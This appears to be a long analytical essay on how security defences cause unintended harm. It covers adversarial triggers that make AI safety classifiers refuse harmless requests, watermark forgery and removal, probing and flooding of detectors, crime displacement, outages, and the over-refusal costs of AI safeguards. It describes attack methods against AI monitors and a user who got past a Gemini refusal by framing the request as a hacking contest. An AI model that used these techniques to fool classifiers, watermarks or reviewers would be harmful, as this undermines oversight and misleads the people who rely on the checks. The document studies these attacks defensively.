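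The researchers tested this on Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. Because anyone can download it, an attacker can study its inner workings. Adding about 30 characters of text, which could be near-nonsense with no obvious threat, made it reject more than 97% of harmless requests. An attacker without access to the model's inner workings could still block about 85%. Llama Guard 3 was also easier to trigger than the original Llama Guard, so improvements to the series had not made it resistant to this attack.

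OpenAI's GPT-4o, which relies on its own training to refuse harmful requests, rejected fewer than 16%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning protected it, but they did not test this, and GPT-4o normally answers without a separate reasoning stage. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures show that the attack can work but are weak evidence about current safeguards.

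The attacker needs a way to alter the victim's template, such as exploiting a software flaw or offering a doctored template for download. Attackers can also corrupt the examples that a company uses to adjust a model. With 20 such examples, the researchers got GPT-3.5 to refuse 78% of requests that contained a harmless-looking trigger sentence. Somebody with this much access could often do worse, but the researchers argue that a run of refusals attracts less attention than a crash.

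They also tried two defences designed against jailbreaks. Both reduced the attack's success, but the safeguard then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests under normal conditions and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones. It seems better to protect the template files and have someone investigate when one user's refusals suddenly rise. The operator should not simply relax the safeguard for that user, because someone trying to evade it could then trigger refusals on purpose to get the exemption.

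### Forged fingerprints

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to check photos being uploaded to iCloud against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. Apple wanted to do this without learning anything about people's other photos, so each user's device would compute a fingerprint of every photo with a program called NeuralHash and compare it with an encrypted list. NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which should give similar pictures the same or similar fingerprints so that a slightly altered copy still matches.

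In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and used it to alter harmless pictures until their fingerprints matched those on a list. They used 20,580 dog photos as a stand-in for the real list. The attack worked on 90.81% of 10,000 pictures. Some altered pictures had visible patches of colour, but in many the changes were hard to notice. An attacker could send such pictures to an innocent person, whose device would then report the matches.

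A NeuralHash fingerprint has only 96 bits, so a huge number of different pictures must share each one. Unrelated pictures occasionally match by accident, and *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) shows two such pairs from a collection of 14 million images. A forger who has the program doesn't have to wait for an accident, because they can compute which pixel changes bring a picture closer to a chosen fingerprint.

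Apple had planned for false matches. It expected to set a threshold of 30 matches before anyone reviewed an account, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). Apple's servers would also compare the matching images with the list again, using a different hash, before a person saw them, according to a description by Apple quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork. A forger who has never seen that hash cannot easily make an image that matches under it. The 90.81% figure applies only to the check on the device, so framing somebody would have been much harder than fooling that check.

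Struppek and colleagues agree that a separate hash on the server would help. But a server can compute a hash only from an image it can read, which weakens the promise of privacy. They also worry that a forger who controls the list, such as a government, could alter pictures popular with its critics, spread them on social media and see whose devices reported a match.

### Forged watermarks

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in an AI model's output that lets a detector recognise the text. In a common scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words) into green and red lists at each step, and the model favours green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary text contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A detector with a threshold of four standard deviations above that average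 flags the text at about 129 green tokens.

Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, give an example of watermarked text that scores 5.98 standard deviations, or about 142 green tokens out of 200. In the simplest version of the scheme, each token's colour depends on the token before it, so replacing one token can change the colour of at most two. Three replacements therefore leave at least 136 green tokens. That is enough for the detector to still attribute the text to the AI company, even if the three new words have turned praise into abuse.

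Pang and colleagues had GPT-4 make such edits automatically, changing fewer than three words to make a passage false or reverse its meaning. About 94% of the edited passages still passed as watermarked, and in a sample of 100 that the researchers read, 92 were both fluent and wrong. The attack works because designers make watermarks survive small edits, so that a student can't remove one by swapping a few words. The researchers suggest adding a digital signature, because any edit breaks it and a forger can't make a new one without the company's private key. But this also means that anyone who wants to hide the text's origin can break the signature by changing a comma.

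More ambitious forgers train their own model on the victim's watermarked text until it reproduces the pattern. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes a test in which Llama 2-Chat refused every harmful request, while the imitation model gave harmful answers to 71% of them. For the typical harmful answer, the detector calculated a 0.2% chance that unmarked text would show such a strong pattern, so an investigator might well blame Llama.

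Recent attacks need less access. *DITTO* (2025) trains an imitation model in a similar way and can strengthen the forged mark without a noticeable loss of quality. *RLSpoofer* (2026) reports a forgery method that needs neither the watermark's rules nor access to the detector, and that reportedly needs few samples. Keeping the detector private would therefore not be enough to prevent forgery.

One countermeasure is to use several secret keys, so that the forger sees a mixture of patterns. In tests by Pang and colleagues, a forgery method that worked 91% of the time against one key worked 13% against three, and almost never against more than seven. But a user who sends the same prompt many times can average over the keys and work out which words the model would choose without a watermark. This removed the watermark in 36% of attempts with three keys, and in over 97% with more than seven.

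Another countermeasure is to look for signs of forgery. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) found that all the forgery methods then available that learned the watermark pattern from examples left statistical traces, and they built tests that reliably detect them. This makes forgery less useful than its success rates suggest. However, the results predate *DITTO* and *RLSpoofer*, and the tests look for traces of learned imitation, which a genuine passage with three altered words doesn't contain.

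To counter those small edits, *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) proposes a watermark tied to the meaning of the text. According to the review of this work in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025), it uses a model trained to respond to edits that change the meaning and ignore those that don't. An attacker would then return to evasion, looking for an edit that changes the meaning for a human reader but that the model ignores.

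### Probing

Suppose Fabrikam's login program displays "unknown username" when the name is wrong and "wrong password" when only the password is wrong. These messages help a salesperson who has mistyped the name, but they also help a stranger who is trying names to see which accounts exist. Eric needed only a username to lock Vishal out. The messages help both people because they show which entry to change, and the program can't detect why someone wants to change it.

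Even a detector's yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. Suppose a bank holds any payment above a secret limit, which is below $10,000. A thief who tries $5,000 learns which half of the range contains the limit, and each further try halves what remains. After ten tries, the thief knows the limit to within $10. If the bank also showed a risk score for each payment, the thief could see which details of the payment made it look suspicious.

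A public watermark detector would let teachers and journalists check whether a text came from an AI model, but it can also help attackers forge or remove the watermark. To forge watermarked text, Pang and colleagues used a program that wrote a passage one token at a time, tried several candidates for each token on the detector and favoured those that raised the score. With about three queries per token, the forgeries passed between 85% and 98% of the time, depending on the watermark. Choosing tokens that lowered the score removed the watermark in at least 96% of cases. For removal, they also used a feature of some AI services that lists the most likely next tokens with their probabilities, which programmers use to find errors.

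They propose adding a little random noise to the score, enough to hide the effect of changing one token. An attacker could normally cancel such noise by submitting the same text many times and averaging the scores. To prevent this, the detector computes the noise from the text itself with a secret key, so the same text always gets the same score. In their test on one watermark, forgery fell to zero while the detector's accuracy dropped only from 98.2% to 97.2%.

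The noise is less effective against removal, because even nearly random word choices weaken a watermark. An attacker who changes several tokens at once may also learn something, but would need many more queries. The researchers therefore recommend limiting how often each user can ask and checking identities so that one person can't open many accounts. The operator then has identity records to protect. Vaguer answers also hurt honest users, who can't correct the problem or argue with the decision when they get a refusal without a reason.

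None of these limits works well when the detector runs on the attacker's own device. *Bugs in our Pockets* warns that an attacker who can see the results of scanning on a phone can test the scanner repeatedly and perhaps copy its model. Attackers can also practise on a substitute. Carlini and Wagner broke detectors without seeing their inner workings, by training similar ones and attacking those. The method is less reliable when the substitute differs from the target. Text that Zhang and colleagues tuned on Llama Guard 3 made Llama Guard 2, a close relative, block 66% of harmless requests, but made GPT-4o block under 1%.

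### Flooding

Many detectors pass doubtful cases to people, who can review only a limited number. Suppose a team can review 60 alerts an hour and normally receives 50. If an attacker adds 40 harmless alerts an hour, 90 arrive and the backlog grows by 30 an hour. After eight hours, 240 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait four hours for review. When the attacker stops, the team can clear only 10 alerts an hour from the backlog, so it needs another 24 hours to catch up.

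The attacker can cause delays without exceeding the team's capacity. In a standard model of queues, which treats the team as a single reviewer and assumes that alerts arrive at random and take varying lengths of time, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

At 50 alerts an hour, the average alert takes 1/10 of an hour, or 6 minutes. At 57 it takes 20 minutes, and at 59 it takes an hour. So nine extra alerts an hour can make the average alert take ten times as long, while the team still appears to be keeping up.

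Attackers can flood reviewers with forged matches, which take little effort to make but which a person must spend time checking. Struppek and colleagues point out that an attacker could spread NeuralHash forgeries across many devices to overwhelm the reviewers. For over twenty years, attackers have also had tools that read an intrusion detector's published rules and generate traffic to trigger them. A flood may make reviewers less careful as well as slower. Chua and colleagues warn that false positives can desensitise users to warnings, and a reviewer who has closed 200 false alarms may look less closely at the next.

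Apple's threshold of 30 matches would have kept accounts with a few accidental matches out of the review queue. It would also have left an account with 29 real matches unreviewed, and because the threshold was public, a forger knew how many pictures to send. Hiring more reviewers helps with the extra alerts, but an attacker can respond by triggering more.

Defenders can also group similar alerts or have an AI model close the obvious false alarms. The model is another detector, so an attacker can try to make a real intrusion look like the false alarms it closes. Defenders can check for this by reading a random sample of the closed alerts, which uses some of the time the model saved.

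## Where does the harm go when one route is closed?

Attackers can also avoid a defence and attack elsewhere, like the competitor who could not get past Fabrikam's login and telephoned a salesperson instead. This is displacement, the first of the seven unintended harms listed by Chua and colleagues. Criminologists have argued about it for decades, because if every burglar who meets a good lock breaks into another house, the lock only changes which house is burgled.

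If the residents of one street install burglar alarms, burglars may move to the next street (spatial displacement) or come when people are home and the alarms are off (temporal). They may break into sheds, which have no alarms (target), talk their way in by posing as meter readers (tactical), or take up shoplifting (offence). Even if they all give up, others may take their place (perpetrator).

Closing one route can also reduce harm elsewhere. On a public housing estate in Kirkholt, extra protection for some houses reduced burglaries across the whole estate, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, give two explanations for such effects: offenders don't know how far the extra risk extends, and they overestimate how much the measure has reduced the rewards. A burglar who has heard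 about new locks in Kirkholt, but doesn't know which houses have them, may avoid every house on the estate.

### When should displacement be large?

In the usual theory, attackers weigh effort and risk against reward. Suppose a thief expects to make $100 an evening from one online shop and $90 from another, after allowing for effort and risk. If the first shop becomes too well protected to be worth attacking, the thief moves to the second and loses only $10 an evening. But if the second shop required new skills or carried a high risk of arrest, the thief might do better to stop. Displacement should therefore be large when the next-best option is nearly as good as the first.

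Where the harm goes also depends on what the attacker wants. A thief who wants money can take it from anybody, so the defender should look for displaced harm among other victims. An abusive former partner who wants to read one person's messages may try that person's other accounts, so the defender should look for other methods of attacking the same victim.

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, career criminals and people with addictions are more likely than opportunists to move elsewhere. If a local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one. Offenders also prefer places and methods they know, so spatial displacement becomes less likely with distance from the original scene.

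The guide describes a case in Newport News, Virginia, where police closed a street market for marijuana. Nobody saw any of its dealers at the other drug market where people claimed it had moved, and that market sold heroin and was much smaller.

Distance probably protects targets less online than offline, because an attacker can use the same program against servers in Leeds and Lima without travelling. Skills still matter, since someone who knows how to guess passwords may not know how to deceive a salesperson over the telephone.

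### Measuring what moved next door

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), which compares the change in crime in a neighbouring area with the change in the protected area. It uses crime counts from before the defence (0) and after it (1) in three areas. A is the protected area, B is a neighbouring area where offenders might go, and C is a control area that the defence should not affect.

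WDQ = [(B1/C1) − (B0/C0)] / [(A1/C1) − (A0/C0)]

Suppose crimes in A fall from 100 to 60, crimes in B rise from 50 to 60, and C stays at 1,000. The top of the fraction is 0.060 − 0.050 = 0.010, the bottom is 0.060 − 0.100 = −0.040, and the quotient is −0.25. Crimes fell by 40 in A and rose by 10 in neighbouring B, so the rise offset a quarter of the gain.

A quotient between 0 and −1 means that displacement cancelled part of the gain. Below −1, the neighbours lost more than the protected area gained. A positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits, and above 1 the neighbours gained more than the protected area did.

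The control area can change the result considerably. If crime in C had fallen from 1,000 to 900, the same counts in A and B would give −0.5. A 10% fall everywhere would have taken A to 90 and B to 45 without any defence. The drop in A attributed to the defence is then 30 crimes, and B has 15 more than expected.

The quotient becomes erratic when a defence barely works. If A falls only from 100 to 98 while B rises from 50 to 60 and C doesn't change, the result is −5. The ten extra crimes in B may have nothing to do with the defence.

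Cahill (2011) applied the quotient to five redevelopment sites in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C., in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*. The neighbouring areas were two rings around each site, extending 1,000 and 2,000 feet. The Washington results consistently pointed to diffusion, while the Milwaukee results were mixed and included some displacement. Cahill recommends the quotient to people without statistical training but notes that it is descriptive. Bowers and Johnson designed it to show whether displacement or diffusion may be present, not to measure its absolute size.

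B can be a kind of attack rather than a place. A bank could use fraud with stolen passwords as A and fraud by telephone as B, if it can find a third kind of fraud that the new defence doesn't affect. But the bank has to guess where the attackers will go before it can count them there.

### What crime-prevention studies found

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder or riskier to commit. Of these, 102 allowed some check for displacement or diffusion, and many allowed several. Two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence in each check was "consistent with" either effect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives these results:

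| What offenders might change | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The near-tie between displacement and diffusion in the bottom row depends on the checks for movement to another place, which make up almost half the total. Without them, 300 checks remain, of which 84 (28%) showed displacement and 52 (17%) showed diffusion. Writers on crime prevention often take the overall figures to mean that displacement and diffusion are equally likely, but those figures are probably too reassuring for computer security, because computer attackers are more likely to change their target or method than to move to another place.

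The percentages are shares of checks, not of crimes, so a trivial shift counts as much as a large one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises using them only as a general guide. In 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare the displaced crime with the reduction in crime, and the displaced crime tended to be smaller. That comparison covered only movement to another place.

A British programme for poor neighbourhoods, the New Deal for Communities, gave a more favourable result. Researchers examined 383 zones around the treated areas and found spatial diffusion of benefit in 23% and spatial displacement in 2%. *Geographical displacement or diffusion of benefit around area based interventions*, a paper from the programme's national evaluation, concludes that policymakers' fears of displacement "look unfounded".

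All these studies will have missed some displacement. Offenders may move to another police force's territory or switch to crimes that victims seldom report. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, which uses a policing experiment in Minneapolis as its example, argues that ordinary evaluations detect displacement poorly, partly because researchers design them to detect the main effect.

### Metal detectors at airports

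American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, after a series of hijackings. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) found that new attempts became less likely once airports had metal detectors and law enforcement at passenger checkpoints, so the detectors seem to have worked.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, modelled quarterly counts of different types of transnational terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988 together, so that they could detect whether a change in one type affected another. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking increased. In the long run, fortifying embassies reduced sieges but increased assassinations. Enders explains in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing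 Terrorism* that he and Sandler expected terrorist groups to respond to costs much as businesses do.

The theory also suggests that people who hijack planes to reach another country would not switch to besieging embassies, because a siege would not get them there, but a group that wants hostages can take them somewhere other than an aeroplane.

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) pooled five studies of airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime-prevention practices, summarises the result as about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The combined effect was not statistically significant.

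The evidence that one kind of attack simply replaced another is weaker than it looks. The total effect was not statistically significant, which means the data could not distinguish it from zero, but this doesn't show that it was zero. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they probably counted many of the same attacks. None of them evaluated the security introduced after 2001. A Public Safety Canada summary says there were almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism.

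Counting attacks also gives a hijacking that ends peacefully the same weight as a murder. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that attackers who switched from protected buildings to people may have caused fewer incidents but greater human harm.

### Chip cards and remote fraud

A thief can easily copy the magnetic strip on a payment card, but a chip uses cryptography to prove that it is genuine. British banks introduced chip cards between 2003 and 2006 and had customers type a PIN in shops. *EMV* (Anderson and Murdoch, 2014) reports that counterfeit fraud rose at first and took five years to return to its earlier level. The cards still had magnetic strips, and customers were now typing their PINs at shop tills as well as cash machines. A thief who captured the strip data and the PIN could make a copy of the card and withdraw cash.

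In shops, the chip worked much better. American Banker's *No Easy Fixes For United Kingdom's Growing Card-Not-Present Fraud* reports that losses from counterfeit cards in British shops fell from £105.9 million in 2004 to £31.1 million within a few years. But a chip gives no protection when somebody types a stolen card number into a website. By 2008 such remote fraud cost £328.4 million, or 54% of all British card fraud, according to Electronic Payments International.

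Remote purchases still account for most of the losses from card fraud. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, puts remote purchase losses at £423.5 million in 2025, about 71% of the card fraud total. Counterfeit cards accounted for £4.7 million.

People also began to do much more of their shopping online, so remote fraud would have grown to some extent even if the banks had kept the old cards. The figures have no control group, so they can't show how much of the increase was displacement caused by the chip.

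Anderson compares the chip's effect to a bulldozer "diverting flows of wickedness but not damming them". That fits the early years, but card fraud has since fallen as a share of spending. It was 0.14% of card turnover in 2004, 0.12% in 2008 and, according to UK Finance, 0.057% in 2025. Different trade bodies compiled the early and recent figures, so the comparison is approximate.

Banks later added one-time passcodes to online payments, and criminals responded by tricking customers into revealing the codes. The average loss per remote-fraud case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, a fall that UK Finance partly credits to such checks. Meanwhile the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so total losses stayed about the same. Far more people now have to report a fraud and replace a card.

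Criminals can also persuade customers to send the money themselves. Losses from these authorised payments rose by £92.4 million in 2025, while losses from payments that customers had not authorised fell by £40.8 million. If unauthorised losses were A in the displacement quotient and authorised losses were B, the displaced harm would seem to be larger than the harm prevented. However, there is no control for comparison, and no evidence that the same criminals were involved.

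The mix of authorised fraud changed too. Banks can warn customers when the name on an account doesn't match the intended recipient, which helps against criminals who redirect a genuine payment. Such frauds fell from over half of authorised losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. A name check does little against a fake investment firm whose account is in the name it gives customers. Losses to investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams rose by 35% in a year to £437 million.

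We would expect this pattern if criminals had switched from one method to another, but the timing is uncertain. Investment and romance scams can go on for years before victims report them, so many of the 2025 cases began earlier. UK Finance also wants technology and telecoms companies to bear more of the cost, which gives it a reason to emphasise fraud that starts on their services.

### Closing websites and communities

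Booter sites sell denial-of-service attacks on websites and gamers. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) compared five years of attack measurements with the dates of police actions. After police took down a single site, attacks fell significantly but soon recovered. When a large hacking forum closed the section where booters advertised, attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018 combined takedowns with arrests and cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

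The counts don't track individual customers, but a customer who loses one booter can presumably buy from another, and has to search longer when many close at once. Operators can also move, and Chua and colleagues cite phishing sites that moved to web hosts more resistant to takedowns.

Online communities have more to lose from a move, because much of their value lies in who else is there. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) studied two communities that Reddit banned, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Both set up their own websites, where they had fewer posts, active users and newcomers than on Reddit. But users in the pro-Trump community showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation after the move. The drop in activity may overstate the effect of the bans, because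 the study would have missed members who scattered elsewhere.

Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organising harassment, was harder to shut down. Several technology companies withdrew their services from it in late 2022. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) found that some activity moved to Telegram, a messaging service, while visitors used the forum's other web addresses. After several weeks of interruptions, the campaign against the forum lost momentum and users returned to the main site. The companies failed to close the forum, but its activity and traffic ended up at about half their earlier level.

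### Users whom an AI company turns away

Displacement between AI models is likely to be common, because a user whose request one model refuses can paste it into another within seconds. Some models can run on the user's own computer, where no company can close the account. These alternatives exist whether or not the first company adds a defence, unlike a weakness that the defence creates in the company's own model.

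There is much less evidence on displacement among people who misuse AI than among burglars. AI companies publish threat reports about accounts they have caught misusing their models. In November 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described how its Gemini model refused a request from a China-linked user. The user then claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest, asked again and got help. This was displacement to another method, and it took only a few words.

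OpenAI's October 2025 threat report describes users of Chinese-language accounts who used ChatGPT for phishing and malware. They also asked about automating more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. They were evidently willing to use more than one model, but they asked about DeepSeek before OpenAI closed their accounts, so the case doesn't show that a ban made anyone switch.

A developer can see what an account did before it was banned, but usually not what its owner did afterwards on a competitor's service. It also can't count the misuse it failed to detect. It therefore has only part of A in the displacement quotient, and neither B nor C. If detected misuse falls after a new safeguard, some users may have given up, but others may have changed models or learned to hide better. To separate these explanations, competitors would have to pool comparable counts from before and after the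 change, and even then they would miss misuse of models running on private computers.

### Does displacement make defence pointless?

Displacement cancels a defence completely only if all the attackers move and do as much harm in the new place. Most neighbourhood studies suggest that this doesn't happen. Attackers who change route also usually give something up, because if they had preferred the new route, they would probably have been using it already.

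However, a defence that leaves attackers worse off does not always make the public safer. An assassination may be a terrorist group's second choice after a hijacking and still kill more people. The defender therefore has to estimate how much harm the likely substitute would do, as well as how many attackers would choose it.

Even a temporary fall in attacks can be worthwhile. If booters launch 1,000 attacks a week and a police operation cuts that by a third for ten weeks, it prevents about 3,300 attacks, although the weekly number then returns to 1,000. Whether that justifies the operation depends on its cost and how much damage a typical attack does.

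The objection is stronger when the person who buys the defence doesn't suffer the displaced harm. A driver still gains if a steering-wheel lock sends a thief to the next car, and a bank still gains if fraudsters move to a competitor. Neither could tell from their own records whether the criminals had moved on or given up crime. Chua and colleagues ask how a defence might "displace harm to others", and answering that often requires figures that only those others hold.

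A measure is hardest to justify when it closes one of many similar routes and the attacker only wants money. Taking down a single booter comes close to this, and so may a refusal by one AI model when several others will answer. A defender in that position gains more by making the substitutes less useful. Copied British cards, for example, still worked in countries where machines accepted a magnetic strip. UK Finance attributes the long decline in counterfeit fraud to chips in British cards and to the later spread of chips around the world, which left criminals with fewer places to use the copies.

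## What does a defence cost the system it protects?

Displaced harm mostly falls on other people, but a defence can also harm the system it protects. This can happen with no attacker involved, as when a Fabrikam salesperson forgets a password and can't log in. The damage may be an outage, a blocked customer or a short delay for millions of people. People who are repeatedly obstructed by a defence also find ways around it, which can leave the system less secure than before.

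### Twenty-five minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors. Its firewall holds the contents of incoming requests in memory, inspects the requests and blocks those that look like attacks. On 5 December 2025, an improvement to this firewall took down a large part of Cloudflare's network (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare's firewall could hold 128 KB of a request, but websites built with Next.js accept up to 1 MB by default. While protecting customers against the React2Shell flaw, its engineers decided to raise the firewall's limit to match. During the gradual rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules could not handle the larger size. No customer traffic depended on the tool, so they switched it off using a different system, which sends a setting to every server within seconds.

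Some firewall rules block a request, and others run a further set of rules. The testing tool relied on the second kind. Engineers disabled its rule with Cloudflare's emergency switch, following the written procedure, but nobody had used the switch on that kind of rule before. The servers skipped the test rules, as intended. Because of a bug that had been in the code for years, they then tried to read the results of the skipped rules, found none and returned an error to the visitor.

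The setting went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network a minute later. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. For those 25 minutes, the affected websites returned errors to almost every request. These websites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare carries.

The outage affected only customers who were on an older version of Cloudflare's software and had its managed firewall rules turned on.

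The engineers were much less careful with the change that looked harmless than with the one that looked risky. If they had first sent the harmless-looking change to 1% of servers, and those servers had carried a typical mix of traffic, the errors would have hit about 0.28% of traffic instead of 28%. A similar Cloudflare outage on 18 November had also begun with a security change that reached the whole network at once. The company had promised gradual rollouts for such settings but had not finished introducing them.

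Cloudflare also plans to make more of its software "fail open". If a configuration file is corrupt, the software will return to an earlier working state or let traffic through unchecked, instead of dropping requests as it did before. This keeps websites running, but an attacker who can break the check can then get past it. If the software fails closed, meaning it drops requests, the same attacker can shut the website down. A newspaper would probably rather risk letting an attacker through, while a bank would probably rather risk going offline. Cloudflare expects to let customers of some services choose.

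### The missing twenty-first value

CrowdStrike's Falcon is an EDR product, the kind of software that ransomware gangs try to switch off. On 19 July 2024, an update to Falcon crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate.

Falcon runs a program called a sensor on each computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends each sensor files of patterns to look for, so it can respond to a new kind of attack without changing the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern introduced that February. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare them with.

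Nobody noticed for five months, because the tests and the first real patterns all had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never read the missing value. One of the patterns sent out on 19 July required a specific value in field 21. The sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, reached memory outside the list and failed. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, so the failure crashed Windows as well.

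CrowdStrike's program for checking pattern files before release used the same faulty definition and expected 21 values. Microsoft's certification programme had also tested the sensor, but only with the pattern files that existed at the time. CrowdStrike then released the new file without a staged rollout.

At both companies, a fault went unnoticed until someone used a value or rule that no test had covered. The final trigger in both cases was configuration, which reached customers faster than new code would have. Cloudflare could reverse its setting centrally, but many of the crashed Windows computers crashed again on restarting, and staff had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

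CrowdStrike has since added the missing check, tests that try a specific value in every field, and staged rollouts. Customers can also decide when they receive pattern files. Staged rollouts delay protection, however. If an update goes to four groups of customers six hours apart, the last group waits 18 hours, and attackers were scanning for React2Shell within hours of its disclosure. A company could let urgent updates skip the stages, but Cloudflare's engineers caused their outage while responding to an emergency.

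### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's false positives do less harm than an outage, but they occur every day. Suppose a filter checks 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Because 999,900 messages are harmless, the filter raises about 1,000 false alarms a day and 99 correct ones, so only 9% of its alarms are real.

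Most people expect a much higher figure from a filter that is so rarely wrong. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains the surprise by people's habit of ignoring the base rate, which is how common the thing they are looking for is to begin with. Bayes' theorem takes it into account. If M means that a message is malicious, H that it is harmless and F that the filter flags it, then

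P(M|F) = P(M) · P(F|M) / [P(M) · P(F|M) + P(H) · P(F|H)]

With the numbers above, the probability that a flagged message is malicious is 0.0001 × 0.99 / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001), or about 9%. It would still be about 9% if the filter caught every malicious message, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 50%. Axelsson therefore calls the false alarm rate the limiting factor in intrusion detection.

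His own example is a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. The log and intrusion figures are assumptions, though he thinks them reasonable, and a larger share of alarms would be real on a network under constant attack. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be real, and he expects that nobody would care when the alarm went off.

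Axelsson had no experiments on security staff to support this, so he relied on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships. These studies suggested that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. He also repeated old advice to burglars to break into an alarmed building during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

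Acting on every alarm is expensive, but a detector is useless if everyone ignores its alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from this dilemma and analyses policies that set a waiting time before the organisation responds. Another option is a second check. In the message example, the odds that a message is malicious start at 1 to 9,999, and each flag multiplies them by 0.99/0.001, or 990. After one flag the odds are about 1 to 10. After a flag from a second, independent filter with the same error rates, they are about 98 to 1. Real filters tend to wrongly flag the same odd but harmless messages, so in practice the second flag raises the odds by less.

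### What AI safeguards cost

A filter on an AI model often acts without a human reviewer, so a false positive means a harmless request is refused. Researchers call this over-refusal. Running the filter also adds computing costs.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on how much one of its defences added to computing costs and refusals. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that look for dangerous requests and answers, mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In Anthropic's automated tests, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant, according to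 Anthropic's post of the same name.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. A very cheap check called a linear probe reads the model's internal signals while it writes. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, which happened with about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier helps to make the final decision. The first check can afford many false positives because it only passes cases on. The researchers compared this system with three others:

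| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 test queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design: separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both together | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

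The computing overhead has fallen impressively, to roughly 1% for the final system when it guards the Opus 4 model, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The same post reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% came from a small sample of conversations, and the company's side-by-side comparison shows a drop of about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The security figures are also uncertain, because the last three rows are based on two, five and one serious weaknesses.

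A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in every million requests. If ten of those million requests were dangerous, at least 98% of the refusals would affect harmless users. These users are unlikely to be a random selection, because a filter for biological weapons may often block biologists but will seldom block someone who wants a poem.

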